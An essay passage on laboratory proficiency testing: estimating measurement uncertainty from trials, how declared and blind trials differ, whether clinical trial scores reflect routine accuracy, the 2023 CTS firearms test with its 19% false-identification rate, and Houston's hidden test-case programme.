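Wallace (2010), in *Proficiency Testing as a Basis for Estimating Uncertainty of Measurement*, showed how a forensic laboratory can use its trial results to calculate a margin of error. For blood alcohol, he calculated the uncertainty from the differences between a laboratory's results and the participants' mean, which requires many past trials. For breath-alcohol analysers, he used the spread between laboratories directly, which works when there have been few trials. He considered either approach useful in toxicology for estimating how well laboratories agree, but not for estimating absolute accuracy, since the participants' mean may be wrong.

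The calculation for blood alcohol can be quite simple. Suppose that in ten trials a laboratory differed from the participants' mean by +1.2, −0.8, +2.1, +0.5, −1.6, +1.9, +0.4, −0.3, +1.5 and +1.1%. (These figures are invented too, and ten trials is fewer than one would want.) One reasonable estimate of its uncertainty is the root mean square of the differences *d*:

*u* = √(Σ*d*² / *n*)

This comes to 1.3%, or about 0.001 at a level of 0.080, so a margin of two standard deviations would be plus or minus 0.002. The laboratory's results are 0.6% too high on average, and the root mean square includes this offset as well as the scatter.

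Trials yield much more information when used this way than when scored as right or wrong. As the earlier table of upper bounds showed, 20 pass/fail trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. With 20 measured errors, a laboratory can estimate their standard deviation to within about 16% of its value, and with 50 to within about 10%. These figures use the approximation 1/√(2*n*) for the relative standard error, which assumes that the errors are roughly normally distributed. Blunders such as swapped labels don't follow that distribution, so the laboratory still has to count them, and 50 trials without one are compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

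Trials can also show whether the uncertainty margins that laboratories claim are wide enough. In some forensic trials, participants reported an uncertainty with each result for blood alcohol, breath alcohol or controlled substances. A statistically significant number of them underestimated it, giving intervals that too often excluded the participants' mean or the assigned concentration.

Underestimating measurement error can have serious consequences for a driver. The blood-alcohol report described earlier gave 0.082 plus or minus 0.004, or three standard deviations either way, at a coverage probability of 99.7%. If the laboratory's true standard deviation were twice what it believed, that interval would include the true value only 87% of the time. It would miss in more than one case in eight, compared with about one in 370 at the stated coverage.

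It doesn't follow that most laboratories, or any particular one, understate their uncertainty. But a defence lawyer could check a laboratory's claim by asking for its past trial results. If it claims 95% coverage, about one in 20 of its intervals should miss the true value. If five of its last 20 had missed, luck would be a poor explanation, because a laboratory with correct margins would miss five or more in only about one of every 400 sets of 20.

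Here a trial supports a claim about the accuracy of results. The claim covers only ordinary measurement error, and it assumes that the laboratory treats trial samples like routine ones.

### Declared and blind samples

That assumption is doubtful. Laboratories show their scores to customers and accreditation assessors, and Thompson and colleagues concede that this pressures analysts to excel in the trial instead of using it to check routine work. They add that organisers usually cannot detect or prevent this.

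*Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008), commissioned by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes anecdotal reports that some medical laboratories tested trial samples several times and submitted the average, or gave them all to their best analyst. Some reportedly compared answers with other laboratories before submitting them. The average of four independent measurements has half the random scatter of a single measurement. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) and their regulations prohibited these practices and required laboratories to test trial samples in the same way as patients' samples.

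The most direct way to find out whether laboratories treat declared samples specially is to send the same laboratory the same sample twice, once openly and once in disguise. LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) did this in *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, using urine prepared to resemble that of people addicted to drugs. They sent samples to hospital administrators and officials at methadone centres, who submitted them to their usual laboratories as ordinary patients' specimens. The same laboratories also received identical samples by post through a CDC trial programme they already belonged to. A difference between the two sets of results therefore could not be due to harder samples or a different group of laboratories.

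*Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) summarises two comparisons of declared and blind trials in drug-testing laboratories in the 1970s. One covered 24 laboratories and the other 10. In both, laboratories missed more drugs when they did not know they were being tested. The false-positive rate was higher in the blind samples in the larger study, but lower in the smaller one.

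The conflicting results on false positives may be due to chance, because few laboratories took part. But a declared trial could produce extra false positives. An analyst who knows that a sample is a test may well expect it to contain a drug. If she looks harder, she will probably find more of the drugs that are there, but she may also report one that is not. A declared trial would then understate the false-negative rate and overstate the false-positive rate.

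Declared trials in the 1980s gave fairly reassuring figures. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90 to 95% among about 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme, and 94.9% among 465 in another. Only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in either. Neither figure shows how many of the errors were missed drugs and how many were false positives.

*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) reported a pilot study of 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. The researchers submitted urine samples both openly and blind. Some samples were drug-free, and the rest had common drugs added at concentrations typical of casual use. The laboratories did about as well on the open samples as participants in existing programmes, but they produced more apparent false negatives on the blind samples.

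The word "apparent" matters because Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty both in running the blind trial and in comparing its results with those of the open one. Such a comparison can go wrong when, for example, a laboratory detects a drug below its reporting cut-off and properly reports a negative, or when the customer submitting a disguised sample has not ordered a test for every drug in it. Some of the gap may therefore be unrelated to how carefully analysts worked.

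The same pattern has appeared in medical testing. Mejia and colleagues cite a 2001 comparison of blood-lead testing at two large state laboratories. It found higher error rates on blind samples than on declared ones, which suggested that the laboratories were making special efforts on the declared samples.

*Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared how well laboratories in New York State identified fungi in declared and blind conditions. The declared results came from 188 laboratories between 1982 and 1994. The blind results came from 88 of those laboratories, which had identified fungi from patients' specimens during routine work in 1989 and 1991. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, but significantly higher in the blind programme for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi. The declared trials used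 ideal specimens grown in the best conditions, so easier material may explain part of the difference.

An organiser can make declared samples more like real ones, which would address part of the problem that Reilly found, but analysts could still take extra care with samples they know to be tests. LaMotte and colleagues' design is valuable because it isolates the effect of this extra care.

Error rates from the 1970s or 1980s can't be applied to a drug laboratory today because instruments and methods have changed too much. The direction of the difference between declared and blind trials is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on how people behave when they know they are being tested, and it still appeared in the blood-lead comparison of 2001. Only a new comparison could show how large the difference is in a modern alcohol or drug laboratory.

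US federal workplace drug testing uses blind samples as well as declared ones, because its Mandatory Guidelines require participating laboratories to conduct blind testing, as Mejia and colleagues note. Forensic laboratories rarely do so: only 10% ran any blind trials in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a blind programme that the Houston laboratory has since started, which covers toxicology. Part of the difference between workplace and forensic testing must be practical, since a urine sample and its form are much easier to fake than a crime scene.

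Requiring blind samples does not by itself produce a useful error rate, because any one customer will send few. Suppose an employer submits 80 drug-free blind specimens in a year and the laboratory gets every one right. The 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 3.7%, so an employer that tests 10,000 drug-free employees would have to allow for up to 370 false positives. If 50 employers with the same record pooled their results for that laboratory, the 4,000 drug-free specimens would lower the upper bound to about 0.07%.

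### Whether better trial scores mean fewer errors for patients

Clinical laboratories in the United States have decades of trial data, so one might expect to find good evidence there that trials improve routine testing. For most of the substances on a federal list, CLIA regulations require at least three trials a year with five samples each. To pass, a laboratory must usually get four of the five results within a specified range. If each result independently has a probability *e* of falling outside that range, the chance of passing is

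(1 − *e*)⁵ + 5*e*(1 − *e*)⁴

| Chance that each result is unacceptable | Chance of passing one trial |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 73.7% |

A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong will pass more than nine trials in ten. Peterson and colleagues cite figures from 1998 in which hospital and independent laboratories had satisfactory results in 97% of trials, and other sites, including doctors' offices, in 91%. If every laboratory within a group were equally good, those pass rates would correspond to unacceptable results on about 6% and 11% of samples. The same pass rates could also occur if a few very bad laboratories accounted for most of the failures, in which case the rest would have much lower error rates.

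Organisers often grade a clinical laboratory against others that use the same instrument or method. If the instrument reads 5% too high in every laboratory that uses it, they can all get perfect scores. Peterson and colleagues consider this a real concern for tests of LDL cholesterol and of haemoglobin A1c, which doctors use to monitor diabetes, because several of the available methods are biased relative to a reference method. The trials also cover only the analysis, so they generally miss errors made earlier, such as a specimen taken from the wrong patient.

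Participation could still make laboratories better. The CDC-commissioned review found plenty of support for this in experience and anecdote, but no single study that unequivocally showed that taking part reduces errors in routine testing of patients' samples.

Trial scores improve with experience. In CDC data for 1994 to 2005, performance improved on most of the tests examined. Peterson and colleagues list six possible reasons. Laboratories may have corrected faults in their methods, adopted more accurate methods or trained their staff better, all of which would benefit patients. But laboratories may also have become familiar with the programme, organisers may have improved the samples and forms, and persistently poor performers may have dropped out. It is unclear how much each contributed.

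An invented example shows how much dropouts can change the failure rate. If 90 laboratories each fail 5% of their trials and another 10 each fail 40%, the overall failure rate is 8.5%. If the 10 weak laboratories then stop doing the test, the rate falls to 5%, although no laboratory has improved. Those laboratories' patients are better off only if their samples now go to a more accurate laboratory.

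Some evidence suggests that this may have happened. *The Quality of Proficiency Testing* (Westgard, 2008) contrasts the review's account with a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The share of all laboratories with trial failures fell from about 12% in 1998 to about 7% in 2003. But among laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists, most of them in hospitals, it rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003. Westgard worries that the weakest laboratories did not close but switched to "waived" tests, which CLIA exempts from trials and routine inspection. By his count, about 157,000 of the 193,000 registered laboratories did only waived tests or simple microscopy by medical staff.

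The best evidence of a real benefit comes from laboratories that investigated their failures. In a College of American Pathologists study that Peterson and colleagues describe, laboratory directors reviewed the causes of repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations found and corrected a problem with instruments, methods or other technical aspects of testing. The directors attributed only 4.4% of the failures to the trial's format or materials. In another study, more than half of the laboratories had set looser limits for their daily control checks than the instrument's manufacturer recommended. An instrument that drifts out of calibration gives wrong results for patients as well as for trial samples, so correcting these faults almost certainly prevented some errors. The number is unknown because nobody measured the error rate on patients' samples before and after the corrections.

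More recent work has not closed this gap. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* covers 3,807 trial samples sent to specialised hospitals in northwest Ethiopia, where the failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022. The odds of failure were about seven times as high where laboratories had not taken corrective action after earlier problems, which fits the idea that laboratories improve by investigating their mistakes. But the study still measures trial scores, not errors in routine work. Leaving out the correct unit of measurement was just as strongly associated with failure, and a laboratory might do this on an unfamiliar trial form without ever doing it on a patient's report.

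Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibration checks, where a pass does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but a failure invalidates any claim of accuracy. The point about passing holds for proficiency trials of clinical laboratories, but the point about failing seems too strong if a laboratory can fail because of a missing unit.

A programme in South Korea checks routine results more directly. *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance* describes how a central laboratory, usually every month, randomly selects about 5% of the microbes that participating centres have isolated from patients and repeats their drug-resistance tests. Because the samples come from routine work, the organisers do not have to imitate real cases. However, the central laboratory can also be wrong, and a retest cannot reveal that a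 microbe came from a different patient than the one recorded.

Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, had already described the link between trial and routine performance as difficult to establish. Peterson and colleagues asked for studies that would follow the same laboratories for years and compare their trial scores with their error rates on patients' samples. Randomly retesting those samples could provide the error rates. If laboratories with better scores also had fewer discrepancies on retesting, a customer would have some reason to treat the scores as a guide to routine accuracy. Showing that the trials had improved accuracy would be harder, since careful laboratories are likely to do well on both.

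## The 2023 bullet comparison test with a 19% false-positive rate

A firearms examiner who compares two bullets reports an identification (one gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) is a major seller of firearms proficiency tests. Scurich and Albright note that false-identification rates on these tests have generally been 1% or less. On test 23-5262, released in October 2023, participants wrongly matched three of the four questioned bullets to a suspect's gun about 19% of the time.

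### How CTS made the test

Each participant received a box of five items. Item 1 was three bullets, described as test shots from the suspect's CZ 75 pistol. Items 2 to 5 were single bullets, supposedly recovered from a crime scene. The participant had to say whether the suspect's pistol had fired each one, and the correct answer was no for all four.

Items 2, 3 and 5 came from a second pistol, a CZ 40B. Its rifling, the spiral pattern inside the barrel, leaves impressions on a bullet that match the first pistol's in number, width and direction of twist. These class characteristics could not separate the two guns, so participants had to rely on the fine scratches left by accidental imperfections in each barrel. Item 4 was easy to eliminate because it came from a Desert Eagle, which has a different type of rifling.

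The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the leading professional body in the field, later set up a committee to investigate the results. Its report, AFTE (2024), describes how CTS made the test. Staff at an accredited host laboratory fired one pistol at a time, in batches of about 120 cartridges, while a CTS representative counted and sealed the bullets. After each batch, two certified examiners checked a random 10% for quality and consistency, but they did not compare one batch with another. CTS then packed the boxes at its own offices, opening one batch at a time.

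These precautions protect the ground truth, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had swapped bullets. They do much less to ensure that the boxes are equally difficult.

Before the general release, CTS tried the test on three laboratories. All three eliminated item 4 and called items 2 and 3 inconclusive. One eliminated item 5, and the other two called it inconclusive. One laboratory said the test was the most difficult proficiency test it had ever received, though closer to casework than usual. Another comment was that the marks on the item 1 bullets did not repeat well from one bullet to the next.

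CTS was not concerned that eight of the nine answers on the hard bullets were inconclusive. Some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun when the class characteristics agree, so CTS treats inconclusive and elimination as equivalent answers in such cases. The trial run was also too small to reliably reveal a risk of false identifications. In the full test, 61 of the 280 participants (21.8%) made at least one. If each of the three laboratories in the trial run had the same risk, there was still a 48% chance that none of them would make a false identification.

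### Why CTS accepted two answers

CTS knew that elimination was the true answer for every questioned bullet, but its assigned value for items 2, 3 and 5 included both elimination and inconclusive. It had to consider the participants' consensus as well as the laboratory policies against elimination. Inconclusive was the most common answer on all three bullets, although it never quite reached half. In Collaborative Testing Services' *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024), the company's president, Christopher Czyryca, wrote that it follows ISO/IEC 17043 when it sets assigned values, and that knowing the ground truth does not rule out a different consensus among participants, or none at all.

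AFTE's committee objected that nobody can know the consensus until all the answers are in. Scurich and Albright reply that an organiser can establish it beforehand with a panel, and that CTS in effect did so with its three trial laboratories. They seem to be right about this test, since CTS had already decided at that stage that inconclusive answers were acceptable.

The scoring rule also affects what examiners report, as an investigation at the Fort Worth police laboratory showed. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Laboratory Self-Disclosure No. 22.17* (2023) describes the laboratory's policy of not counting a documented inconclusive answer as an error, even when the consensus was definite. On one firearms test, three of the four participants answered inconclusive when the consensus was elimination. The fourth, the laboratory's director, gave the consensus answer, but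 took the test after the provider had published that answer. The laboratory recorded all four as successful.

Fort Worth's quality manager, who had no firearms training, never overrode an examiner's explanation for an inconclusive answer on a firearms comparison. The commission concluded that the policy gave examiners an incentive to choose "inconclusive" whenever a comparison was hard. The laboratory also found 15 tests, in several disciplines, that staff had submitted after the answers were released, but the commission could not determine whether any of the staff had looked at the answers first.

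An accreditation rule can push examiners toward definite answers. ANAB requires the laboratories it accredits to report an unexpected test result within 30 days, and it counts an inconclusive answer as unexpected when the expected answer is definite. ANAB has said that an unexpected answer is not necessarily inappropriate. But at least one participant in test 23-5262 took the rule to mean that only a definite answer would pass, and reported a false identification instead of the inconclusive result they had planned to report.

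### Four error rates from one set of answers

The published counts are as follows. Item 4 has only 279 answers because one participant left that part of the form blank.

| Answer | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 5 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (false) | 57 | 51 | 53 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 137 | 135 | 3 |
| Elimination (true) | 88 | 92 | 92 | 275 |

They yield at least four error rates, depending on which answers go in.

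| Answers included | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All answers on items 2, 3 and 5 | 161 / 840 | 19.2% |
| All answers on all four items | 162 / 1,119 | 14.5% |
| Items 2, 3 and 5, leaving out inconclusives | 161 / 433 | 37.2% |
| Items 2, 3 and 5, counting inconclusives as errors | 568 / 840 | 67.6% |

The 19.2% is the ordinary false-positive rate for the hard bullets. It is how often these participants declared a match when the bullets came from two different guns with the same rifling characteristics. This rate would be relevant to a defendant whose pistol resembles the one used in the crime.

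Adding item 4 lowers the rate to 14.5%, but only because CTS chose to include one easy bullet. If it had included three, and participants had done equally well on each, the rate would have been 9.8%. An average over easy and hard bullets is useful to a court only if casework contains them in proportions similar to the test's. The one false identification of item 4 was probably a mistake in filling in the form, because the participant concluded in writing that a second firearm had fired the bullet.

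The 37.2% is the share of wrong answers among the definite answers on the hard bullets. Scurich and Albright put the false-positive rate without inconclusives at "as high as 35%", slightly below the rate calculated from the published counts. The chance that a reported identification is false is a different measure, the false-discovery rate. It was 100% in this test because none of the questioned bullets came from the suspect's gun.

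On the hard bullets, 67.6% of answers failed to reach the true answer, elimination, so the comparison cleared the suspect's gun in only about one case in three. Whether an inconclusive result counts as an error is disputed, and participants whose laboratories forbid such eliminations could not have given the true answer.

The test also contained no true matches, so nobody can use it to calculate a false-negative rate or tell whether a cautious participant would have recognised the right gun. About 47% of participants eliminated item 4 and called everything else inconclusive, which CTS accepted as correct. Some of them may be good at distinguishing guns, while others may answer "inconclusive" to anything difficult.

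The 840 answers also contain less information than 840 independent answers would, because all of them concern the same two pistols and each participant supplied three. If false identifications had occurred independently at a rate of 19.2%, about 47% of participants would have made at least one. Only 21.8% did, and they averaged 2.6 false identifications each.

### Who made the errors

CTS gave the committee a breakdown by accreditation and by country. It covers 279 participants, leaving out one who answered "inconclusive" to everything.

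| Group | Participants | At least one false identification |
|---|---|---|
| A: released results to ANAB or A2LA, another accreditation body | 191 | 16 (8.4%) |
| B: other participants from accredited laboratories | 38 | 13 (34.2%) |
| C: accreditation unknown | 50 | 32 (64.0%) |
| United States | 195 | 18 (9.2%) |
| Abroad | 84 | 43 (51.2%) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. If the error rates were equal, the probability of a gap at least this large would be below 0.00001 for each comparison, according to the committee's chi-square tests.

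It is less clear what does explain them. CTS staff separated groups B and C by searching the internet for each customer's accreditation, a method the committee calls imprecise. Group B includes both laboratories accredited by bodies other than ANAB and A2LA and laboratories that could have released their results to ANAB or A2LA but did not. The committee suggests that some of the latter may have given the test to trainees. Group C may include private practitioners, and CTS cannot tell whether everyone who submits answers does casework.

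The laboratories in group A could not have withheld bad scores, because they had to agree to release their results before they knew the answers. But the published figures do not break down each accreditation group by country. If most laboratories in groups B and C were abroad, differences in training or reporting rules between countries could explain much of the apparent effect of accreditation.

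The percentages in this table are shares of participants, so they are not directly comparable with the 19.2%, which is a share of answers. AFTE did not publish the number of false identifications in each group, but the totals limit the possible range. The 61 participants who erred could have made at most 183 false identifications on the three hard bullets, and they made 161, or 22 fewer. The 18 in the United States therefore made between 32 and 54 of them, out of 585 American answers. That puts the American false-positive rate on the hard bullets between 5.5% and 9.2%, well below 19.2% but several times the usual 1%.

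### Examiner mistakes and test design

Four examiners who had made false identifications told AFTE's committee how it had happened. One had taken CTS tests since 1998 without reporting a wrong or inconclusive answer. This examiner saw that items 2 and 3 matched each other much better than they matched item 1, and correctly eliminated both. Item 5 did not seem to match items 2 and 3, so the examiner concluded that a different gun had fired it. The examiner then compared it with item 1 and saw enough agreement for an identification. A colleague who knew the result endorsed it.

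The second was the examiner who misread ANAB's rule. After 32 hours of comparisons over 45 days, this examiner planned to report three inconclusive results. Three days before the deadline, the laboratory added the rule to its quality manual, and the examiner switched to identification, the nearest definite answer. The third had done independent casework for about six months and also believed that a test had to have a right or wrong answer. The fourth said that the next step in a real case would have been to fire more test bullets, which the test did not allow.

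The committee also surveyed participants and received 119 usable replies. Fifteen came from people who had made at least one false identification of items 2, 3 or 5, and together they reported 38 false identifications. For 18 of these, they said they had seen sufficient agreement in the marks. For the other 20, they said they had seen some agreement but relied on other reasoning, most often an assumption that some of the bullets must match. A few thought that an inconclusive answer was forbidden or inappropriate. Their average confidence was only moderate.

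If that split held for all 161 false identifications, those based on the marks alone would give a false-positive rate of about 9%. This estimate is shaky because only about a quarter of those who erred replied, and they gave their explanations after learning they had been wrong. The other errors might also occur in casework. Scurich and Albright point out that police submission forms sometimes ask the laboratory to match certain bullets to a certain gun, which creates much the same expectation.

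AFTE's committee found no single cause. It put most weight on examiners' reasoning, including a tendency to mistake a few coincidental scratches for meaningful agreement on bullets that had few scratches. Scurich and Albright argue that this emphasis overlooks or plays down faults in the test and in the discipline, such as consensus scoring, an easy item that could not separate good examiners from mediocre ones, and variation between boxes.

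The committee's own measurements support them on the last point. It scanned ten boxes with an instrument that scores the similarity of two bullets' surfaces from 0 to 1. Averaging the published scores gives these results:

| Bullets compared | Did one gun fire both? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 bullets with one another | Yes | 0.22 |
| Items 2, 3 and 5 with one another | Yes | 0.37 |
| Item 1 bullets with items 2, 3 and 5 | No | 0.18 |

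The suspect's pistol marked its bullets so inconsistently that they scored barely higher against one another than against bullets from the other gun. The boxes also differed, with items 2, 3 and 5 scoring an average of 0.23 against one another in one box and 0.58 in another. One committee member bought two boxes and judged that only the bullets in the first could support definite conclusions. Murphy (2024) notes in *CTS Error Rates, 1992* that nobody can reproduce hundreds of test bullets precisely, so some variation is unavoidable.

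Poorly marked bullets are a good explanation for the inconclusive answers but a weaker one for the false identifications, because an examiner who finds few repeatable marks is supposed to report an inconclusive result. The test made mistakes more likely by using these bullets and giving the impression that something should match, but most participants received similar boxes and did not make an identification.

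If the boxes went out more or less at random, the pooled rate is still a fair average over easier and harder boxes, and bullets in real cases vary too. Scurich and Albright therefore seem to go too far in arguing that pooling the answers makes no sense when participants did not take the same test. The variation does, however, make it unfair to rank participants against each other. It also weakens consensus scoring, because a participant with well-marked bullets gets credit for an inconclusive answer that was appropriate for someone else's box.

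An organiser could remove most of the variation by sending everyone copies. Scurich and Albright describe a 2021 experiment in which Law and Morris cast nearly exact plastic replicas of cartridge cases and gave them to examiners. The conclusions still varied significantly, so the examiners must have judged the same marks differently. Scurich and Albright also want participants to rate their confidence in every answer. An analyst could then estimate how well each examiner distinguishes matching from non-matching pairs, regardless of how willing that examiner is to commit to a conclusion.

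### Why earlier tests gave about 1%

Peterson and Markham (1995) collected the results of CTS firearms tests from 1978 to 1991. AFTE's *Proficiency Test Results from Peterson and Markham Article*, a summary by Stephen Bunch of the FBI Laboratory, gives the counts from 12 tests. Laboratories made 12 false identifications in 1,141 comparisons of items from different sources, a rate of 1.1%. Excluding inconclusive results, the rate was 1.2%, compared with 37.2% in 2023.

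The older tests were probably much easier. Participants in them called 15% of the different-source comparisons inconclusive, compared with 48% for the hard bullets in 2023. Bunch explains that examiners seldom eliminate a gun based on microscopic marks and usually rely on a difference in class characteristics. He expected that a test consisting mostly of bullets from different barrels with the same rifling would properly produce mostly inconclusive results, and test 23-5262 came close to that.

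The president of Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) acknowledged commercial pressure to keep its tests easy, according to a 2016 document from the US National Commission on Forensic Science that Scurich and Albright cite. But customers had also complained that the tests were not challenging enough to judge ability, and CTS designed test 23-5262 partly in response. CTS concedes that the test was harder than it intended and has promised additional quality checks, but it still considers the results meaningful.

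Other CTS data have similar limits. Australian government laboratories took 3,176 CTS tests in 21 forensic disciplines between 2005 and 2015. They made errors even though staff knew they were being tested and colleagues reviewed the work. They never submitted results for 262 of the tests, or 8%. If they were more likely to withhold results when a test had gone badly, the submitted results would understate the error rate.

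According to Scurich and Albright, CTS says its tests do not establish error rates for an industry. That applies to both the 1% and the 19%, so a prosecutor who quotes the older 1% figure cannot consistently dismiss the newer 19% as the result of a mere proficiency test. Scurich and Albright face a similar difficulty, because they warn that CTS results cannot be assumed to represent the risk of error in casework, yet conclude that the 2023 rate undermines the claim that examiners' identifications are highly accurate. These statements are compatible only if the second means that accuracy is not uniformly high across all comparisons, which the test does support.

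### Whether to pool laboratories' results

AFTE's committee strongly recommends against calculating an overall false-positive rate from test 23-5262. It relies on a 1996 report on DNA evidence, in which the US National Research Council objected that pooling results could penalise the better laboratories, since one laboratory making several errors on a test could substantially raise the rate for everyone. The council also thought that error rates based on past tests would almost certainly be wrong, because laboratories investigate their errors and are unlikely to repeat them. It preferred to consider the risk case by case, in light of the laboratory's record.

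Koehler wants jurors to start from a pooled error rate, and he rejects the claim that industry-wide rates from well-constructed tests are irrelevant to the risk of error in a specific case.

Suppose 100 laboratories each make ten comparisons, and one gets all ten wrong while the others make no mistakes. The pooled error rate is 1%, which is too high for 99 of the laboratories and far too low for the other one, as the council feared. But 1% is the right starting point for a juror who has no idea which laboratory handled the evidence, so the objection matters only if someone can identify the better laboratories.

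The gap between American and foreign participants in test 23-5262 is so large that a court in the United States would have no reason to start from a rate that combines them. When groups demonstrably differ like this, each should have its own rate, though that rate is still pooled across the group's members.

A single laboratory's record, or even a state's, is usually too short to justify an exemption. None of the 18 participants from Texas made a false identification on this test. If each had carried the American average risk of 9.2%, there would still have been about a 17% chance that none of them made one. Texas may well have better examiners, but average examiners with some luck could also have produced these results.

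The council's point about correction is reasonable for an error with a specific cause, such as a misread rule in a quality manual. But a laboratory can correct only the errors it discovers, and it usually doesn't learn the right answer in casework as it does after a proficiency trial. Rhode Island's laboratory had caught an earlier misidentification and still issued another in the Pawtucket case.

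Koehler has the stronger general argument, but he is defending well-constructed tests, and 23-5262 does not meet his conditions. Participants knew they were being tested and were not randomly selected from examiners who testify, and all the hard comparisons involved one pair of pistols that had not been sampled from casework. A court should not adopt 19.2%, or even the lower American range, as the base rate for firearms identification. It could reasonably use the result to reject testimony that examiners' false-positive rate is below 1% whatever guns they are comparing.

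## Houston's programme of hidden test cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises test evidence as police evidence, so its analysts, unlike the participants in test 23-5262, are not supposed to know when they are being tested. The laboratory is a local government corporation, independent of the Houston Police Department but working mainly for it. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the introduction to a collection of articles, describes how the laboratory emerged from a notorious failure of justice to become an exemplar of forensic science. The laboratory began hiding test cases among real ones in September 2015 and is one of the few forensic laboratories to have published the results of such tests.

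### From a false name to a report

Hundl and colleagues describe how the laboratory's quality staff prepare a drink-driving case to test the toxicology section. The staff first invent a driver. They take a name and date of birth from a website that generates fake identities, choose a Houston address from an online map and make up a Texas driving licence number. The police department has given them access to its records system, so they can obtain a genuine case number from about the right date. They buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's labels and put three tubes into the kind of kit that officers use. They then fill in the form as if they were the officer and the person who drew the blood, and seal the kit with the officer's initials.

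The staff take the kit to the police property room, which gives it a barcode and sends it back to the laboratory the same day. Most other kinds of evidence also need a request for analysis, and the analyst can see who made it. Several police officers have let the quality staff submit requests in their names. The staff then tell the officer about the test, so that he doesn't reveal it if an analyst calls with a question. Software introduced in 2017 can hide from everyone outside the Quality Division which cases are tests.

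Toxicology cases go to analysts at random. In the drugs section, supervisors give hidden cases to analysts who do not sit next to each other. In the fingerprint section, managers assign most hidden cases so that no examiner meets the same false identity twice. After the laboratory issues its report on a toxicology case, the quality staff compare the reported alcohol concentration with the vendor's figure. The result is satisfactory if the vendor's figure falls within the laboratory's margin of uncertainty.

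Other sections need different materials. For firearms cases, the section's managers fire guns from the laboratory's reference collection or guns the police were about to destroy. They can mark each bullet with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner cannot see, to track which gun fired it. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers leave prints on glass or tools, and the local fingerprint database holds their prints under false names.

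By 2018 the target for each section was 5% of its monthly casework, based on the previous year's average. That meant 30 drug cases and 14 toxicology cases a month, but only one firearms case.

### Costs and giveaways

The supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood tubes, while the laboratory spent about $28,000 on ordinary proficiency tests. Neither figure includes labour. Five people in the Quality Division worked on the programme, though one did most of the work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff. Analysts also have to work the hidden cases, which takes time from real ones.

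The harder problem is keeping the cases hidden. Analysts spotted some toxicology cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed almost identical readings from what turned out to be the same sample. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the reference collection. Another said a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never analysed that gun. A print specialist noticed fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold one.

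An analyst who correctly reports a hidden case gets a $10 Starbucks gift card, and one who is wrong pays $1. An analyst therefore gains on average by guessing whenever the chance of being right is better than one in eleven. The laboratory wants analysts to report their suspicions because a hidden test that an analyst recognises but doesn't report is in effect a declared trial. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. This need not distort the results if analysts looking for tests take equal care with all their cases.

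### No unsatisfactory results in 861 hidden cases

From September 2015 to December 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 cases and completed 901. It judged every completed case satisfactory, and analysts recognised 51 as tests. But 40 of the 901 were firearms verifications in which the second examiner knew that the first examiner's conclusion was being withheld. Managers could choose real cases for these verifications, so some may not have had a known answer. Analysts recognised 5.9% of the remaining 861 hidden cases.

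The upper bounds below use the earlier formula for a record without errors, with each case counted as one trial.

| Section | Hidden cases completed | Recognised as tests | 95% upper bound on unsatisfactory cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Print comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Print processing | 34 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11.3% |
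| Biology | 16 | 0 | 17.1% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 52.7% |

Leaving out the recognised cases changes these bounds only slightly. For firearms, the bound rises to 12.7%.

Pooling all 861 cases would give an upper bound of 0.35%, but more than three-quarters of them involved blood or drugs. If firearms examiners got 10% of their cases wrong and nobody else made any mistakes, the laboratory would still have had about a 7% chance of this perfect record, and its overall error rate on such a mix of cases would be about 0.3%. The pooled bound could therefore be correct for the laboratory as a whole while a defendant in a shooting case faced an error rate more than 30 times the overall rate. Koehler's recommendation to pool refers to examiners who do the same kind of work.

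Even within toxicology, the 381 cases bear on different errors. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 of them, completed by July 2018. The blood contained alcohol in 228 cases and no alcohol in the other 89. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the false-positive rate. The 228 positives give an upper bound of 1.3% on the rate of missed alcohol. In 2017, when the laboratory had 189 cases, its director, Peter Stout, told a symposium that the error rate was below 3% for samples with alcohol and below 9% for samples without it.

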